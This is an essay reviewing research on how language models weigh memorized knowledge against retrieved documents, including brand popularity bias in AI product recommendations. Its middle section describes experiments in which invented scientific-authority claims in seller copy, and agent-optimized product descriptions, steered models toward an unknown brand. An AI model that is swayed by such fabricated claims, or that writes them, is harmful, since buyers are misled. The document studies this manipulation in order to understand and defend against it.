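Most ways of making a model follow its documents also make it easier to mislead. Overriding a prior therefore helps only if the new evidence is more trustworthy than the memory it replaces. For recommendations, it also matters what a buyer can infer from a famous name, and who loses when a model favours it.

### What a well-known name can tell a buyer

If good products tend to become popular, a model with no other information about two moisturizers should rate the more popular one higher. Researchers on recommender systems debated this before people asked chatbots what to buy. *Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil* (2021) attributes popularity partly to quality, which a recommender should take into account, and partly to conformity, which leads people to choose popular items against their own taste. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023)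 accepts that giving best sellers extra attention may not be a problem if they are better, and calls some claims of harm too general.

Popularity isn't always a good guide to quality, however. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2017) presents a simple model of a cultural market in which exploring the alternatives takes effort. Choosing popular items helped the best ones rise only when that effort was moderate. When it was lower or higher, choosing popular items was more likely to hold the best ones back.

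Some buyers also value popularity for its own sake. A common phone, for example, has more accessories and repair shops. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (2023) distinguishes these buyers from those who use popularity only as a rough sign of quality they can't observe. A system that treats every choice as proof of quality may serve the first group reasonably well, but it significantly harms the second.

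Monaco and colleagues add that many users may expect established names. These arguments are weakest where reputation can't reflect a real difference, as with expensive brands of a medicine also sold as a cheap generic.

### Who loses when the prior stays

If a model ranks unfamiliar names lower, new companies have the clearest complaint, because they can lose recommendations just for starting after the model's training ended.

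Memory also goes out of date. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o answered 90.7% of general trivia questions from memory, but only 63.3% of questions from FreshQA, which includes time-sensitive and more complex questions.

A third concern is scale, because a popular model can repeat the same brand preference to millions of people. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI agents choose among eight products in a mock online shop. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% under an even split. Some staplers, including Arrow's, received no purchases. An update to Gemini moved a substantial share of purchases from some products to others. The products differed in price and reviews as well as name, so these figures show that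 purchases were concentrated but don't isolate the effect of brand names.

*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites early evidence that AI agents' purchases vary less than people's, but notes that researchers have hardly studied how this affects whole markets. The theoretical worry comes from Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that when many decision makers adopt the same algorithm, everyone can end up worse off because they all make the same mistakes. This can happen even if the algorithm is better than what each used before.

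Concentration may not last, though. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), agents acting for shippers showed extreme agreement on the first day. Whether that agreement persisted depended on how the market's prices, capacities and ratings responded. Concentration could last longer in software because an app can take on almost any number of customers, while a trucking company is limited by its number of trucks.

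### A rule for conflicting facts

For questions of fact, a simple rule is to follow whichever source is right more often. Suppose a model's memory is right on 80% of questions of a certain type, and a website is right on 90%. If their errors are independent, the website alone is right on 18% of questions (0.2 × 0.9), and memory alone is right on 8% (0.8 × 0.1). Both are wrong on 2%, and the table assumes that their wrong answers differ.

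| Website's accuracy | Conflicts, as a share of all questions | Website right in a conflict | Memory right in a conflict | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 64% | 29% | 7% |
| 70% | 44% | 32% | 55% | 14% |

If the model's memory is right 80% of the time, the model should follow a website that is right 90% of the time and keep its memory over one that is right only 70% of the time. This holds even if the errors aren't independent. Cases where both are right count equally toward each accuracy, so the difference between how often only the website is right and how often only memory is right always equals the difference between their accuracies, here 10 points. Independence affects only how confident the model should be in its choice.

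The rule assumes that each question has one right answer and that both accuracies apply to the question at hand. A memory that is right 80% of the time overall might be right 98% of the time about capital cities and 50% of the time about the chief executives of small firms. The model also has to estimate both accuracies, including that of a web page with no listed error rate.

The more likely answer may still not be safe enough to give. *Don't Pick a Winner* shows that if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a model should answer only when its best candidate is more than 50% likely to be right. Both conflicts in the table meet that threshold. If the harm is three times the benefit, as it might be with a drug dose, the threshold rises to 75% and neither conflict meets it. The model should then report the disagreement instead of choosing a side.

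The paper also explains why no fixed preference between the document and memory suits every service. If a model's score is its right answers minus its wrong ones per hundred questions, a model that always follows the document scores 80 when 90% of documents are right and 40 when 70% are. A model that always relies on a memory with 80% accuracy scores 60 in both cases.

Web documents can be badly wrong. In May 2024, a search engine showed users an AI-generated answer that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, repeating a joke from a forum. A service can limit retrieval to sources it trusts, but *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) points out that such a collection can't cover every question. Open web search covers almost everything, but its sources vary in quality.

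### What happens when models believe sellers

Product pages are a harder case than forum jokes, because sellers write them to persuade. In their second experiment, Chu and Hou gave a famous skincare brand and an invented one identical specifications, then added marketing copy only to the invented brand's description. Without the copy, the invented brand won about 4% of the time. Claims about limited stock, expensive alternatives or the harm of going without the product raised this to between 10% and 13%. Claims that the product was popular with other users raised it to 50.7%, and claims of scientific authority to 73.3%.

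The authority copy stated that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants had confirmed its effect. The researchers had made all of this up. They also tried a vaguer version and a more extravagant one:

| Authority claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from dermatologists, no details | 13.8% | 15.0% | 11.7% |
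| Dermatologists and a clinical trial | 55.0% | 68.8% | 99.3% |
| Stanford laboratory, named journal, award and 97% approval | 8.8% | 92.5% | 100% |

Only Claude became more sceptical as the claims grew more extravagant. Chu and Hou estimate that the middle version of the claims was worth as much as 0.17 extra stars or a 15.3% discount, although it cost nothing to write.

A real trial would be a good reason to switch brands, but a seller can claim one whether or not it took place. An unchecked claim is therefore weak evidence and should change the odds only slightly. A stronger prior for the known brand would have protected buyers here.

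In the third experiment, one famous brand with neutral copy competed against nine invented brands, and the researchers varied how many of the nine used the authority claims. The table shows each brand's share of recommendations:

| Invented brands making the claims | Famous brand | Each brand making them | Each invented brand not making them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 0% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% | 0% |
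| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% | 0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% | 0% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% | – |

An invented brand gains by making the claims whatever its rivals do, but almost all the benefit disappears when all nine make them. Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant does best by acting selfishly, yet all end up worse off than if they had all held back. The comparison is loose, because the invented brands received nothing when all of them held back and 0.7% each when all made the claims. They end up worse off only if the copy costs them more than that small gain is worth. Buyers lose more clearly, since they face nine false claims.

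A claim seems to affect the models' choices when it sets one product apart, whether or not it is true. When the other nine products all claimed trials, the models still chose the famous brand 93.8% of the time, even though it would have been the only product without a trial if those claims had been true. The brand's recovery therefore doesn't show that the models detected false claims.

Rewrites that preserved the facts had no such effect in Monaco and colleagues' experiment, but sellers can automate the search for wording that works. Allouah and colleagues had an AI agent edit product descriptions using competitors' sales data, and one round of edits significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of their experiments.

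### Training a model to judge its documents

Models already treat some kinds of sources as more credible than others. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting tables about invented people, products and organizations, so the models couldn't rely on memorized facts to choose between them. The models generally preferred tables attributed to government bodies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, which is a form of popularity bias. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse these preferences. Fine-tuning reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

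Huang and colleagues use the term "situated faithfulness" for a model's ability to answer correctly whether the document it is given is right or wrong. GPT-4o did poorly at this. On questions based on mistaken Reddit posts, it answered 84.1% correctly from memory but 12.5% after reading the post. Across six datasets, with right and wrong documents counted equally, its accuracy was 53.9%.

Telling GPT-4o that the document might be wrong and letting it weigh the document against its own knowledge raised that average by up to 24.2 points. Unlike the "Verify" prompt in Lai and Huang's tests, this approach allowed an answer from memory. Huang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o was better at judging its own knowledge than at judging documents. A rule based on its confidence in its own answer reached 74.3%, while one based on its confidence in the document reached 62.1%.

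The smaller Llama 3 8B needed training. The researchers had it write arguments for trusting the correct source and for trusting the wrong one, then used DPO to make it prefer the former. This raised its average from 53.5% to 62.4%, but the benefit depended on how good its memory was:

| Questions and method | Right document | Wrong document |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit questions, ordinary prompt | 89.8% | 9.7% |
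| Reddit questions, after training | 87.5% | 71.6% |
| FreshQA, ordinary prompt | 91.3% | 2.7% |
| FreshQA, after training | 70.0% | 29.3% |

Scepticism about the documents helps only when the model has good knowledge to fall back on or the documents are often wrong. If nine documents in ten were right, the trained model would score 86% on the Reddit questions, up from 82%, but its score on FreshQA would fall from 82% to 66%.

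Later methods use reinforcement learning. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) has the model first answer without the retrieved document. If that answer is correct, training encourages the model to repeat it when given the document, while also rewarding good answers based on the document. On multi-step questions with wrong documents, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 43.9%, compared with 26.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. With right documents, it rose from 65.7% to 75.1%, slightly below the 77.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The untrained model scored only 25.9% without a document, well below 43.9%, so the training must have done more than protect existing memories.

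Retrieved pages can contradict the model or each other. In *ReCon*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that when training mixes both kinds of conflict, the kind with the stronger training signal crowds out the other. Their method gives the neglected kind extra attempts, restarting failed answers at a point where the model was unsure. It raised Qwen2.5 7B's score for overlap with the correct answer from 76.6 to 82.8, and from 53.3 to 58.7 on a test set from a different source than the training data.

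Unlike these methods, *Don't Pick a Winner* lets a user state how reliable the documents are. Its system has the model write notes from its pre-trained knowledge, estimates how reliable each note is, and combines these estimates with the stated share of correct documents. The paper scores each method by subtracting wrong answers from right ones per hundred questions. When only a quarter of the supplied contexts were fully correct, the system scored 45.3 with a Qwen model, against 29.4 for the best alternative. But the researchers supplied the true share, which a real service would have to estimate.

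The system also transferred poorly. On the altered documents of *ClashEval*, its Llama version scored −29.1, while a method that ignored the documents scored −9.5. It assigned its answers there an average 49% probability of being correct, but only 18% were. It did not improve results on questions about housing law, where the model's knowledge was too limited to correct anything.

### What a good system should aim for

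For facts, the aim is fairly clear. A system should estimate how reliable its memory and the retrieved documents are for each question, and give the answer that is more likely to be right. It should lean towards recent documents for prices and officeholders, and be slow to drop a well-established fact because one page contradicts it. It should also tell the user when good sources disagree. Value judgments matter mainly in deciding how harmful an error would be, which determines how sure the system must be before it answers.

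When a system recommends products, it should weigh a brand name according to how well the name predicts that the product will suit the buyer. A long record of satisfied customers is a reason to give the name weight, but frequent mention in the training text alone is not. The system should also give little weight to a seller's claims until it has checked them.

Even with a perfectly calibrated system, the interests of buyers and unknown brands would conflict. Suppose a known brand satisfies 90% of its buyers, and unknown brands with the same description satisfy 85% on average. The known brand is the best recommendation for each buyer, but if the system always recommends it, the unknown brands never get the customers and reviews that would show which of them are better than average. Sending 500 of 10,000 buyers to unknown brands would leave about 25 more people dissatisfied and give those brands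 500 chances to earn a review.

Whether that trade is fair depends on how much weight one gives to today's buyers, new companies and future competition, and measuring the model can't settle it. A chatbot can avoid part of the problem by listing both products and explaining that one has a longer record. An agent that buys on its own has to pick one, so its developer must decide how often it should choose an unknown brand, or let the user decide.
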